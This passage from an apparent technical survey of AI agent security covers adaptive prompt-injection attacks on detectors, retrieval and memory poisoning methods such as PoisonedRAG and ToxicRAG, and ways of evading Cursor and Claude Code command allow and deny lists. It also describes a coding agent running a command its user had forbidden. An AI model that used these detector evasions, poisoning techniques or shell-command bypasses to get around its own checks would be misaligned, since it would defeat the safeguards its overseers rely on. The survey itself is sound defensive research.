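Even this raised success rates considerably on an agent running GPT-4o-mini. The rate rose from zero to 28.0% against PIGuard, from 12.6% to 33.4% against DataFilter, a model that removes injected text from tool results, and from 7.2% to 15.4% against Protect AI's detector. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, the rate against PIGuard rose only from zero to 4.6%, so the weakness of GPT-4o-mini explains part of the larger increase there.

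The success of the adapted attacks depended as much on the user's request as on the detector. With PIGuard on GPT-4o-mini, they succeeded 17.3% of the time when the user specified the whole task, and 54.2% when the user told the agent to do whatever a document said, as with a to-do list.

Ma and colleagues compared AutoDojo with four earlier adaptive attacks, giving each the same number of tries. AutoDojo succeeded 52.4% of the time against the undefended agent, while the best of the other four succeeded 23.1% of the time. An estimate of a defense's strength can therefore become outdated when someone publishes a better attack, even if the defense and the model stay the same.

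### Training on a wider range of attacks

One response to these results is to train the model on better attacks. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, argue that earlier defenses fail because they judge whether a text resembles known injections. An attacker can then keep the same goal but reword the injection so that it no longer resembles them. For example, a command can become a noun phrase in a sentence about what the team agreed at its morning meeting, which leaves no imperative verb for a detector to recognise.

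Their method, RETA, trains the model to reason before each tool call about whether the call follows from the user's request. The user's request stays the same however the attacker rewords the injection. An attacker model supplies the training examples. It earns one reward for succeeding and another for using a strategy unlike its earlier ones. Without the second reward, it would keep repeating one approach that works.

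He and colleagues tested RETA and seven other defenses on two small models. The table shows average attack success rates on one of the models, Qwen3-4B, over five kinds of fixed attack and six kinds of adaptive attack.

| Defense | Fixed attacks | Adaptive attacks | Utility without attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.3% | 32.1% | 61.9% |
| Sandwich | 17.1% | 16.3% | 60.8% |
| Prompt Guard | 10.3% | 27.9% | 63.9% |
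| PIGuard | 3.3% | 33.8% | 63.9% |
| MELON | 3.9% | 20.8% | 54.6% |
| Meta SecAlign | 3.5% | 12.5% | 64.9% |
| RETA | 2.9% | 2.9% | 60.8% |

PIGuard blocked nearly all the fixed attacks but made no real difference against adaptive ones. The sandwich defense did much worse than PIGuard on fixed attacks but better on adaptive ones, so a developer who compared the two only on fixed attacks would have chosen the wrong one.

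RETA's result is encouraging because it shows that training can help against attacks the model didn't train on. But the adaptive tests used only 40 cases, so one success changes an attack's success rate by 2.5 percentage points. The most successful attack, a search modelled on the one by Nasr and colleagues, succeeded in three of the 40. No human attackers took part, and the people who designed the defense ran the tests.

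Adaptive attacks on Meta SecAlign succeeded 12.5% of the time here and 96% of the time in the tests by Nasr and colleagues, which is a good reason for caution. The two evaluations used different models, cases and budgets, and nobody has yet attacked RETA with the larger budget.

### One attempt, ten attempts, a hundred

An attacker who can send one email can usually send more. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

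1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>

The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that strong attacks in a benchmark by the security company Gray Swan succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. Narisetty and colleagues give the same figures but attribute them to a Gray Swan test of coding agents with an adaptive attacker, so it's not entirely clear what counted as an attempt.

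If each attempt independently had a 4.7% chance of success, an attacker would have a 38% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts and a 99% chance in a hundred. The reported figures are lower, which means that failures tend to cluster, probably because some cases are much harder to attack than others. For example, the attacker might succeed on 7.5% of attempts in 63% of the cases and never in the rest.

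| Attempts | Reported | Every case at 4.7% | 63% of cases at 7.5%, the rest at zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38.2% | 34.1% |
| 100 | 63.0% | 99.2% | 63.0% |

This simple mixture fits almost exactly, but it doesn't prove that 37% of the cases are safe. Other mixtures would fit about as well, including some in which attacks on the hard cases succeed after a few thousand attempts. Similarity between attempts could also produce the pattern, because a model that ignores one version will often ignore the next.

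Because of this gap, a developer can't use the success rate for single attempts in place of a test with many attempts. The formula would have greatly overestimated the attacker's success rate against Opus 4.5 at a hundred attempts. It could underestimate the rate for an attacker who learns from each failure, because *p* would then rise over the course of the attack.

Attack success also depends on where the agent works. According to VentureBeat, the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, reports no successes in 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a graphical interface with extended thinking, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the rate was 78.6%, or 57.1% with additional safeguards. The same model resisted every injected instruction in HiddenLayer's benchmark, which used fixed templates.

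### What developers report now

Newer models resist indirect prompt injection much better. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes a comparison from the system card that Anthropic published with Claude Opus 5 in July. The comparison shows the chance that an attacker succeeds within 15 attempts on an indirect injection benchmark.

| Model | Success within 15 attempts |
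|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.8% |

Single attempts on Opus 5 succeeded 0.2% of the time. These numbers come from a company comparing its own models with its competitors', although The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* attributes the test to Gray Swan, an outside firm. Opus 4.5 was tested on a different benchmark, so the difference between 33.6% and 2.0% doesn't measure progress from Opus 4.5 to Opus 5. Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 were tested on the same benchmark, and the success rate fell substantially between them.

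Although a 0.2% success rate is a low risk for one user, an attacker can target many people. Someone who sends an injection to 1,000 people whose agents run Opus 5 could expect about two successes, if the benchmark's attacks are typical. That average holds even if the attempts aren't independent.

The Decoder also reports that no attack on Opus 5 as a browser agent succeeded across 129 scenarios. If the scenarios are independent, a common rule of thumb (3/*n* for *n* trials with no successes) puts the upper limit of the true success rate, with 95% confidence, at about 2.3%. This limit applies only to scenarios and attacks like the ones tested, and an attacker can look for others.

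Developers have been careful about claiming a solution. OpenAI, as quoted by Narisetty and colleagues, said in December 2025 that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes an adaptive attacker's 1% success rate as a meaningful risk and not a solved problem. Whether 1% is acceptable depends on what the agent can do. It may be fine for an assistant that suggests restaurants, but few companies would accept it for one that can pay invoices.

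### Are the attackers realistic?

When the search attack faced a detector in the tests by Nasr and colleagues, it received the agent's responses and the detector's confidence score after every attempt. Someone who emails a stranger's assistant normally gets neither. The lower attack success rates in AutoDojo suggest that this feedback matters, though the two papers used different models and cases.

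But an attacker can often create the same conditions on their own computer. Prompt Guard, PIGuard and Protect AI's detector are all available to download, so anyone can test attacks against them for as long as they like and send only the version that works. This testing is less reliable if the attacker has to guess which model or settings the company uses.

Nasr and colleagues set no serious limit on computing power because they wanted to know whether a defense can be broken at all. In their view, a defense that can be broken with a day's work on a cluster of GPUs isn't secure in the way a cipher is. This is the right standard for a system that guards something valuable. But the effort of making a better attack may deter a prankster who leaves the same text on a hundred web pages. A live system can also block a sender after repeated suspicious messages, while the search attack could fail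 hundreds of times without consequence.

Companies use several defenses together, while the researchers mostly tested them one at a time. Nasr and colleagues say that they also got past combinations of guardrails, and their results for Meta SecAlign give some idea of what a second layer adds. Meta SecAlign alone let through 96% of the search attacks, and adding PIGuard reduced this to 64%. But PIGuard let through only 61% on the ordinary Llama model that Meta SecAlign is based on, so the special training added nothing to it. MELON did benefit from being paired with Meta SecAlign, letting through 84% instead of 95%.

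Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors a useful but limited layer of defense, because they are easy to install and stop some unsophisticated attacks. Many of the injections found on the web so far are unsophisticated. The researchers object to treating a low attack success rate on a fixed set of attacks as evidence of security, since even a strong adaptive test can't prove that a defense will hold.

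They left out one group of defenses, those that fix the agent's plan before it reads any untrusted text. In most of their scenarios, the injected text could not have changed such a plan, so rewriting it would not have helped the attacker.

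## Poisoned documents in retrieval

The calendar assistant reads the invitation because the employee asked it to move that meeting. In a document search, the application instead picks passages by comparing them with the question. Someone who can add documents to the collection and guess the question can therefore write a passage that the application will pick.

### How the search step chooses passages

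Before anyone asks a question, the application cuts its documents into passages and runs each one through an encoder. The encoder turns the whole passage into a single embedding, and its training places texts about similar subjects close together. When a question *Q* arrives, the application embeds that too and scores every passage *T*<sub>*i*</sub>:

S(*Q*, *T*<sub>*i*</sub>) = Sim( *f*<sub>Q</sub>(*Q*), *f*<sub>T</sub>(*T*<sub>*i*</sub>) )

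Here *f*<sub>Q</sub> and *f*<sub>T</sub> are the encoders for questions and passages, which may be the same model. Sim measures how similar two embeddings are, usually by the cosine of the angle between them or by their dot product, which multiplies their corresponding entries and adds the results. The application puts the *k* highest-scoring passages into the prompt with the question, and the language model answers from them.

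Real embeddings contain hundreds of numbers, but two are enough for an example. Suppose an employee asks how long the company keeps planning files, and the question's embedding is (0.8, 0.6). The retention policy's embedding is (0.6, 0.8) and the canteen menu's is (0, 1). Their dot products with the question's embedding are 0.96 and 0.60, so with *k* = 1 the model receives the policy. A planted passage with the embedding (0.8, 0.6) would score 1.00 and replace the policy. The score doesn't depend on who wrote a passage or whether it is true.

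### PoisonedRAG

Most later work on retrieval poisoning builds on the attack in *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024). The attacker chooses a target question and a false answer, such as "Tim Cook" when asked who runs OpenAI. The attacker can add a few texts to the collection, but can't read the rest of it or query the model. This level of access is realistic for collections built from public sites. Zou and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that someone could maliciously edit 6.5% of Wikipedia's documents.

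For *M* target questions *Q*<sub>*i*</sub> with false answers *R*<sub>*i*</sub>, the attacker wants a set of planted texts Γ that maximizes

(1/*M*) Σ<sub>*i*</sub> 𝟙[ LLM( *Q*<sub>*i*</sub>, E(*Q*<sub>*i*</sub>; *D* ∪ Γ) ) = *R*<sub>*i*</sub> ]

*D* is the original collection, E gives the *k* passages retrieved from the enlarged collection, and 𝟙 is 1 when the model gives the false answer and 0 otherwise. The whole expression is the attack success rate over the target questions.

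The attacker can't compute this without knowing *D* or the model, so Zou and colleagues replace it with two conditions on each planted text *P*. The retrieval condition is that *P* must be among the *k* passages. The generation condition is that the model must give the false answer when *P* is the only passage it receives. They expect such a text will usually still work alongside other passages.

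A text can easily meet one condition and fail the other. A copy of the question would score very high in the search but would contain no answer. The attacker therefore builds the text from two parts:

*P* = *S* ⊕ *I*

The symbol ⊕ means joining the two texts. *I* is a passage that supports the false answer, and *S* gets the joined text retrieved. A language model can write *I*. An attacker who knows nothing about the encoder uses the question as *S*. With access to the encoder, an attacker can replace tokens in *S* to raise the similarity score, much as GCG tunes a string to make a model follow an instruction.

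Zou and colleagues planted five texts per target question among 2,681,468 clean ones. Five texts are about 0.0002% of that collection, but with *k* = 5 the retriever adds only five texts to the prompt, and all of them can be planted ones. Without access to the encoder, the attack succeeded on 97% of target questions from Natural Questions, a set of real search queries. All the target questions had short, definite answers, so we can't infer from this figure how well the attack would work on open-ended questions.

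### A false statement instead of an instruction

PoisonedRAG's planted texts contain only a false statement, with no instruction like the one in the invitation's note. For the retention question, the attacker might write that the company keeps planning files until the meeting is rescheduled.

Researchers chose false statements partly to get around the defenses against injection. Zou and colleagues found that their attack worked better than a planted instruction telling the model what to answer, and they note that detectors can recognise such instructions. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, considered telling the model to ignore all other passages, but rejected the idea because defenses can detect it. They cite the instruction hierarchy of Wallace and colleagues as an example of such a defense.

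A sentence about how long to keep files contains very little that an injection detector could flag. Prompt Guard 2 looks for explicit attempts to override earlier instructions, and the sentence contains none. A broader detector would have to know whether the sentence is true. The real policy and a forged one might differ only in "two years" and "two months", and nothing in either text shows which is correct.

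Ranking instructions by source doesn't help either, because a false fact doesn't conflict with any instruction, as with the attacker's account number on an invoice. The model answers the employee's question from the documents, as the developer intended, but the answer is wrong. A permission check on the assistant's actions has nothing to block, because the assistant only answers a question. The employee may then delete the planning file, which they are authorized to do.

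### Attacks with a single document

PoisonedRAG works best when the false passages outnumber the true ones. In most of the 50 Natural Questions searches that Zhang and colleagues examined, fewer than three of the top five passages supported the correct answer, so five planted texts would outnumber them. Bin Munir, Ononto and colleagues (2026), in *TRIS*, varied the number of planted texts while retrieving 50 passages per question. One text never succeeded, two succeeded on 47% of questions, and five on 66%.

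Zhang and colleagues designed CorruptRAG for an attacker who can plant only one text per question. The text contains the question, a claim that the correct answer comes from outdated sources, and a claim that the latest data confirms the false answer. This exploits language models' tendency to favor recent information. The attacker needs to know the correct answer but can usually get it by asking the system before the attack.

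In its simplest form, CorruptRAG fills in a fixed template, which may fail if the user asks a related question. For example, a template meant to make the system answer that we live in the 19th century works when someone asks which century we live in, but not when someone asks whether we live in the 19th. In a second version, a language model therefore rewrites the template as a coherent passage. The attacker checks whether a model gives the false answer after reading the passage, and asks for another rewrite if it doesn't. In *One Shot Dominance*, Chang, Li and colleagues describe another single-document attack, AuthChain, which supports the false answer with invented evidence and an appeal to authority.

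Lu, Li and colleagues go further in *ToxicRAG* (September 2026) and invent a history for the false answer. In one example, the question is who played Mr. Willoughby in the 1995 film *Sense and Sensibility*, and the correct answer is Greg Wise. The planted passage says that earlier cast lists credited Wise, then claims that newly found studio contracts corrected this error and that several film archives now credit Hugh Grant.

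Lu and colleagues compared these attacks by planting one document per target question, with *k* = 5. The table shows the lowest and highest success rates across four small models. HotpotQA contains questions that need facts from more than one document, and MS-MARCO contains web search queries.

| Attack | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS-MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG, one text | 30–46% | 22–46% | 34–43% |
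| CorruptRAG, template | 47–58% | 39–49% | 28–45% |
| CorruptRAG, rewritten | 73–77% | 55–63% | 58–62% |
| AuthChain | 80–83% | 67–70% | 53–61% |
| ToxicRAG | 86–91% | 74–80% | 61–63% |

The Natural Questions results are less alarming than they look because almost half the collection was poisoned. Lu and colleagues added 100 planted passages to 115 to 127 clean ones, rather than to the full collection of 2.7 million. On HotpotQA, a third of the collection was poisoned. MS-MARCO was the most realistic of the three tests, with 9,139 clean passages, and there ToxicRAG scored at most a few points higher than the rewritten CorruptRAG. Each figure comes from one run of 100 questions, so a difference of a few points could easily be chance.

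The MS-MARCO test also separates the two conditions. At least one planted text reached the top five for 88% of questions with PoisonedRAG, 83% with the rewritten CorruptRAG and only 66% with ToxicRAG. ToxicRAG still had a slightly higher success rate because the models nearly always accepted its story when it was retrieved. PoisonedRAG's bare claims reached the prompt more often, but the models favored the clean passages more than half the time. The models had between four and eight billion parameters, and larger ones may be harder to mislead. Lu and colleagues tested no defenses.

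### Perplexity filters and fluent text

A developer can filter the retrieved passages before the model reads them. Perplexity filters look for text that a language model finds improbable. Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks*, score a passage *R* of |*R*| words as

f(*R*) = −(1/|*R*|) Σ<sub>*i*</sub> log p( *r*<sub>*i*</sub> | *r*<sub>0</sub>, …, *r*<sub>*i*−1</sub> )

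Perplexity measures how surprising each word is, on average, given the words before it (strictly, this average is the logarithm of perplexity). Strings tuned against the encoder tend to score high, as GCG's strings do, but false statements in ordinary English don't. Bin Munir and colleagues note that text written by a language model is often more fluent than genuine web pages.

Cheng and colleagues found that a perplexity filter missed 40.7% of PoisonedRAG's texts on Natural Questions and wrongly flagged 69.7% of the clean ones. Measuring short windows instead of whole passages reduced the missed texts to 29.2% and the wrongly flagged ones to 20.4%, which is still a lot of clean text to discard.

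The RAGuard defense measures perplexity separately for the two halves of each passage. The PoisonedRAG attack joins a question to a statement, which often makes one half much less predictable than the other. RAGuard flags a passage if the difference is unusually large or either half is unusually unpredictable.

This clue disappears if the attacker can get the passage retrieved without adding anything to its text. *Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on Medical Multi-Modal Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) studies systems that retrieve earlier cases, each an image with a written report, by comparing the patient's image with the stored ones. The attacker's image gets the case retrieved, so the misleading report needs no extra text for that purpose.

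The attacker in this study doesn't know which images doctors will submit, so the attack sorts a sample of the stored images into 40 clusters. For each cluster, it makes tiny changes to the pixels of one image until its embedding is close to the cluster's center, where it will be near many future queries. GPT-5 then rewrites the accompanying report to introduce an error that looks like a reasonable medical judgment, for example by changing "acute" to "chronic". Yang and colleagues avoided blatant errors because a model's medical knowledge is often enough to correct them.

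On a set of chest X-rays, a perplexity filter had no clear effect on how often poisoned cases were retrieved. With the filter, the share of queries with at least one poisoned case in the top five fell from 75.87% to 74.13%, but the share for the top three rose from 60.69% to 62.82%. People also found the poisoned reports hard to recognise. When two doctoral students in medicine searched 200 texts containing two poisoned ones, their average F1 score was only 0.087. With 20 poisoned texts it was 0.486.

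These figures measure how often poisoned cases were retrieved, not how often they changed a diagnosis. In the main test, performance fell by an average of 8.78% across all tasks, models and retrievers, compared with clean retrieval. The most effective filter lowered the top-five rate to 57.89%. It could do this because it checked whether each report matched its own image, and so did not rely on the text alone.

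### Duplicates, paraphrases and larger searches

Other defenses are meant to disrupt the search. An application can remove duplicate passages, so that five copies of a false claim count once. It can also paraphrase the question before searching, since a text tuned to the original wording may then rank lower. Cheng and colleagues tested these two defenses, as well as RAGuard and a voting method called RobustRAG, against PoisonedRAG. The table shows the share of target questions that the system answered correctly.

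| Defense | Natural Questions | MS-MARCO | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Duplicate removal | 13.2% | 20.6% | 16.7% |
| Paraphrased question | 17.5% | 29.4% | 23.1% |
| RobustRAG | 63.2% | 57.4% | 53.0% |
| RAGuard | 99.9% | 97.3% | 98.8% |

Duplicate removal did little because it compared hashes, which are short codes computed from the text. Changing one letter gives a passage a different hash, and a language model can easily write five different passages that make the same false claim. An attack that uses a single document has no duplicates to remove.

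Paraphrasing the question helps only a little because encoders are supposed to give similar embeddings to questions with the same meaning. If a paraphrase changed the embedding enough for the retriever to miss the planted text, the retriever would probably miss many of the relevant clean passages too.

Retrieving more passages to dilute the poison seems to help against a single bare claim. When Bin Munir and colleagues retrieved 50 passages, PoisonedRAG never succeeded with one planted text, but with five it still succeeded on about two thirds of the same kind of question. Cheng and colleagues counted the relevant clean passages for each question and mostly found five or fewer. Beyond those, retrieving more adds passages that don't contain the answer, so they don't contradict the false one.

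RAGuard retrieves 15 passages, removes the suspicious ones and gives the model the best five that remain. Its near-perfect scores partly reflect easy questions, since the system answered at least 99% of them correctly without an attack. Cheng and colleagues also had GPT-4 and human writers produce more natural poisoned texts, and RAGuard still answered at least 97% of questions correctly. But unlike the attackers in the tests by Nasr and colleagues, these writers didn't revise their texts after each failure.

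### Similarity cutoffs

A text that begins with the user's question may match it suspiciously well, so some defenses remove passages with unusually high similarity scores. Others remove passages with low scores because they are probably irrelevant. Neither cutoff helped much in the medical study, because the altered images resembled typical cases and had ordinary scores. Removing high scores lowered the top-five retrieval rate from 75.87% to 70.44%, and removing low scores lowered it to 73.21%.

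A high cutoff is also hard to set, because the search step is supposed to find close matches. RAGuard's published rule, for example, takes 1,000 random passages from the collection and flags any retrieved passage that is more similar to the question than 97.5% of them. In a collection of 2.7 million, about 67,000 passages would score that high, almost certainly including the top 15, so the rule as written would remove nearly everything the search finds. Cheng and colleagues report that RAGuard removed only a few percent of clean passages, so they presumably set the threshold differently in their experiments.

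### TRIS

TRIS, which Bin Munir and colleagues published in September 2026, checks the retrieved passages in up to three ways. A clustering step embeds the passages again with a different encoder, sorts them into three groups and keeps the largest. An overlap check removes a passage if its first 20 tokens share too many words with the question. The overlap is the number of words they share divided by the number of distinct words in the two combined, and the cutoff is 0.8.

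In the consistency check, a language model answers the question from memory, then compares each passage's claim with that answer, one passage at a time. TRIS removes a passage that strongly contradicts the answer, unless the passage contains evidence of a legitimate update or the model isn't confident.

TRIS's fast setting, which relies mainly on clustering and overlap, reduced PoisonedRAG's success rate from 67% to 3% on Natural Questions, from 87% to 14% on HotpotQA and from 64% to 4% on MS-MARCO. Accuracy on Natural Questions rose from 33% to 74%, close to the 76% without an attack, while accuracy on HotpotQA reached 58%, compared with 74%.

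The next table shows how much each check contributed on Natural Questions. In the "copied question" attack, each planted text starts with the question or a light rewording of it. In the "tuned text" attack, the attacker has the encoder and uses it to tune the start of each planted text.

| Checks in use | Copied question | Tuned text | Added time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67% | about 74% | none |
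| Clustering | 33% | 57% | 13 ms |
| Overlap | 4% | about 71% | 8 ms |
| Consistency | 68% | about 71% | 2.9 s |
| Clustering and overlap | 3% | 53% | 12 ms |
| Clustering and consistency | 11% | 27.8% | 2.3 s |
| All three | 9% | 27.8% | 15.2 s |

The overlap check alone accounts for nearly all of the main result. It is a kind of pattern filter that works because the standard version of PoisonedRAG always puts the question first. It would probably also remove a legitimate FAQ page, where the question appears just before its answer.

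An attacker can avoid the overlap check by paraphrasing the question more thoroughly. When Bin Munir and colleagues tried this on Natural Questions, an average of 4.97 of the five planted texts still reached the top 50, and the overlap check caught almost none of them. The attack succeeded 45% of the time with no defense, 32% with clustering and overlap, and 15% after they turned on the consistency check. That check added 16 to 19 seconds per question, compared with about a third of a second for the fast setting. Few people would wait that long for an ordinary search, but they might for a question about a drug dose.

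The 15% figure is uncertain. In a separate test with only 30 questions and a different set of paraphrased texts, the attack succeeded 27% of the time against all three checks. The answering model was GPT-3.5 Turbo, which is several generations old. Bin Munir and colleagues acknowledge these limits and that another defense, TrustRAG, did about as well in the small test. They haven't tested an attacker who knows which encoder the clustering step uses.

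The exception for legitimate updates looks like the weakest point, because CorruptRAG and ToxicRAG both present the false answer as an update, and ToxicRAG invents evidence for it. But Bin Munir and colleagues tested only variants of PoisonedRAG. Removing the exception would make the system reject real news whenever it contradicted what the model learned in training.

The consistency check also works only when the answer is in the model's training data. Bin Munir and colleagues tested it with ten questions about events after the model's training, and it reasonably abstained on every passage, though the other two checks removed all the planted texts. A company's retention period isn't in any model's training data either. People use retrieval largely for questions that the model can't answer from its training, and the consistency check offers no protection for those questions.

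Some planted passages got past every check. In one HotpotQA case, the passage imitated a genuine Wikipedia article and differed only in the name that answered the question. It didn't repeat the question, it clustered with the clean passages, and the false name was plausible.

### Letting the passages vote

RobustRAG, which Xiang, Wu and colleagues proposed in 2024, limits the effect of poisoned passages without trying to identify them. The model answers the question once for each passage, with no access to the others, so a persuasive passage can affect only one answer. Ordinary code then combines the answers.

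Suppose the search returns ten passages about planning files, and each clean one gives the correct period of two years. If one passage is poisoned, two years wins by nine votes to one. The story about a policy change can't affect the other nine answers, however convincing it is, because the model doesn't read it when answering from those passages. If six passages are poisoned and agree with each other, the false answer wins by six votes to four.

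In general, let *c* be the number of passages that lead the model to the correct answer and *m* the number of poisoned ones. If the poisoned passages all agree and the remaining passages give no answer, the correct answer wins only when

*c* > *m*

If all ten retrieved passages would give the correct answer when clean, the system can tolerate four poisoned ones. But many retrieved passages don't contain the answer. If only three clean passages do, three poisoned ones are enough to tie and four are enough to win, even though most of the ten aren't poisoned.

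RobustRAG combines keywords from the answers instead of counting whole answers, so its exact threshold differs. Its guarantee still assumes that the attacker controls no more than a set number of the retrieved passages, and that enough of the others lead to the correct answer on their own. This limit applies to the passages retrieved, not to the whole collection, so five planted texts in a collection of 2.7 million passages can still make up all of the top five results.

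In proving a theorem about RAGuard, Cheng and colleagues treat the retrieved passages as if they were drawn at random from the collection, although the attacker wrote the poisoned ones to be retrieved. The resulting guarantee is also very weak, since with *k* = 5 it never exceeds about 3% correct answers.

Retrieving more passages makes RobustRAG's assumption easier to satisfy. With 50 passages and five planted texts per question, Bin Munir and colleagues measured attack success rates of 2% on Natural Questions and 5% on MS-MARCO. Voting should also work well against CorruptRAG and ToxicRAG, which depend on one persuasive text, as long as several clean passages contain the answer. But an attacker who can plant one document can often plant more, and the assumption fails if enough of them are retrieved.

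The main drawbacks are the computation required and poor accuracy on questions that need more than one passage. RobustRAG needed 31 to 36 model calls per question. On HotpotQA, it reduced the attack success rate to 1% but answered only 5% of questions correctly, since the model often couldn't combine facts from separate passages. In a smaller test with a different threshold, the attack success rate was 3.3% and accuracy was 66.7%. Bin Munir and colleagues couldn't explain all of the difference, and they used a simplified version of RobustRAG, so neither result reliably measures the original's performance.

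### Poisoned memory

Some agents save notes from one session and search them in later ones. A false note has to meet the same two conditions as a planted document, but the attacker doesn't need access to the collection because the agent writes the note. In 2023, Greshake and colleagues demonstrated an injection that an assistant stored and later retrieved. *AgentPoison* (2024), which Bin Munir and colleagues list among the extensions of PoisonedRAG, studies attacks on agents' memories and knowledge bases.

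Suppose the calendar assistant ignores the command in the invitation but saves a summary saying that the company deletes planning files after each rescheduling. Weeks later, another employee asks what to do with an old planning file, and the search returns the note. Because the assistant wrote the note in its own words, it contains no copied question or tuned string for a filter to find. Unless the application recorded the note's source, nothing shows that the claim came from an outside sender. Voting across retrieved documents won't help if this is the only note on the subject, and deleting the original invitation leaves the note in place.

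## Allow and deny lists for commands, tools and web addresses

A developer who can't keep hostile text away from the model can still restrict what the agent does after reading it. A deny list blocks specific actions and permits everything else, while an allow list permits specific actions and requires the agent to ask a person before doing anything else. Ordinary code checks each action against the list, so the check still runs even if an injection has fooled the model.

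Allow and deny lists can contain shell commands, tools or web addresses. A shell is a program that interprets typed commands and starts other programs. Most published failures of command lists come from coding agents, which write many shell commands.

### One command with endless spellings

Cursor is a code editor with a built-in agent. In mid-2025, its auto-run mode let the agent run any shell command without asking, unless the command was on the user's deny list. Backslash Security's *The Denylist Delusion* (2025) describes four ways around that list. For example, an agent could encode a command in Base64 and have the shell decode and run it, or put the command in a subshell, which is a second shell started from the first. It could also write the command into a script file and run the file, so the forbidden command never appeared in the line that Cursor checked.

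The fourth way used quotation marks. The shell removes them before it runs a command, so a command with quotation marks around its first letter does the same thing as the plain command. Empty pairs of quotation marks also change nothing, and anyone can insert any number of them into a word, so every command on the deny list has infinitely many spellings that are not on it.

Word lists that filter text have a similar weakness, but a reworded injection may not work on the model, whereas a respelled command works every time because the shell follows fixed rules.

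Cursor's developers first replied that users should have written better lists, for example by also forbidding shells and the command that makes a file executable. But an agent can get a shell past the list too, by putting quotation marks in its name. Backslash Security sells a scanner for coding agents, so it benefits from showing that the built-in protection is weak, but anyone with a shell can check that a command still runs with quotation marks in its name. Cursor's developers deprecated the deny list in version 1.3.

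The list could also fail without an attacker. In *Agent Bypasses Denylist*, a post on Cursor's forum, a user describes forbidding npm, a tool that starts JavaScript projects, because the agent kept launching a server. The agent still launched it, using a command line that began by setting a variable. It was probably writing an ordinary command, since programmers often set variables that way.

A better checker could remove the quotation marks and skip the variable before comparing the command with the list. It would have much more trouble with a script that builds a command as it runs, because the command doesn't exist yet when the checker reads the line. Predicting what every such script will do is the kind of undecidable problem that Glukhov and colleagues used in their argument about filters.

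### When the checker and the shell read a line differently

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in effect combined an allow list of commands with a deny list of their options. By default it ran certain commands without asking, such as `man`, `sed` and `sort`, because they normally only read and display data. Some of these commands have dangerous options that write files or start other programs, so Claude Code used regular expressions to catch them.

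*Pwning Claude Code in 8 Different Ways* (RyotaK, 2026) reports eight flaws in these checks, each of which let the agent run arbitrary commands without approval. Several came from options missing from the deny list. The `man` command, which displays manual pages, has an option that starts a program to show a page in a browser. Claude Code blocked the one-letter form of that option but not its full name. The `sort` command can pass its data to a compression program, and if that program is a shell, the shell runs the data as commands. The `sed` command edits text using its own small language, which includes an instruction that runs shell commands.

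Git, a program for tracking versions of code, accepts shortened option names. Claude Code's rule blocked only the full name of a dangerous option, so leaving off the last two letters bypassed it.

In other cases the checker and the program parsed the command differently. The `xargs` command starts another program and gives it a list of inputs. Claude Code's rule treated the word after any `xargs` option as that option's value, but some options don't take a value. The checker could therefore treat the program about to run as a value and a harmless word after it as the program.

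The shell can also change a line after the check, because it replaces variables with their contents before running a command. One standard variable contains a space. The checker treats a string with that variable in the middle as one word, but the shell splits it into several, including an option that starts another program. The last flaw let an attacker use variables to build a sequence of characters that the checker would have blocked if it had appeared in the original line.

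In version 1.0.93, Anthropic fixed the eight flaws by replacing the deny list of options with an allow list. The official advisory, reproduced in GitLab's *CVE-2025-66032* (2025), mentions only parsing errors involving the space variable and short options, which are two of the eight flaws. Someone who read only the advisory could miss how much of the problem came from incomplete lists.

### Why an allow list is stronger

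An agent with a deny list runs any command that isn't on the list, while an agent with an allow list asks for approval first. Strange spellings of commands therefore do much less harm under an allow list, because most of them match nothing on it. An attacker has to find a spelling that the checker matches to a permitted command but the shell interprets differently.

Attackers could still find such lines. NVD's *CVE-2025-54131 Detail*, an entry in the US government's database of software flaws, describes how one could get past Cursor's allow list before version 1.3. The shell lets one command contain another and runs the inner one first, but Cursor didn't check the inner command. Cursor's developers fixed this in the same release that deprecated the deny list. HiddenLayer's *Allowlist Bypass in Run Terminal Tool Allows Arbitrary Code Execution* (2025) reports that in versions 1.3.4 up to 2.0,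 an agent could again hide an inner command, this time by writing it in braces, which the shell expands into separate words.

*The Agent Security Paradox When Trusted Commands In Cursor Become Attack Vectors*, by danusminimus, describes a third problem, involving commands built into the shell. These can change environment variables, settings that other programs read, and so change what a trusted command does. Cursor's developers received the report in August 2025 and released a fix in January 2026. In their own guidance, they call the allow list "best-effort" and warn that bypasses are possible.

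Claude Code still had parsing problems after it moved to an allow list. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-25723* (2026) describes a flaw, present until version 2.0.55, that let a combination of `echo` and `sed` write files outside the project folder. The flaw required a setting that accepts the agent's edits automatically. GitLab's *CVE-2026-24887* (2026) reports that a parsing error let untrusted commands run through the file-search command `find`.

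Developers can avoid much of this by not passing text to a shell. If the agent has a tool that only lists the files in a folder, the code can check the folder's name and then list the files itself. That check still has to be correct. According to GitLab's *Advisories for Npm/@Anthropic-Ai/Claude-Code package*, an early version of Claude Code tried to keep the agent in its working folder by comparing the beginning of each file path with the folder's path. Under that rule, an agent restricted to a folder called "app" could also open files in a neighbouring folder called "app-private".

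### Harmless steps that do harm together

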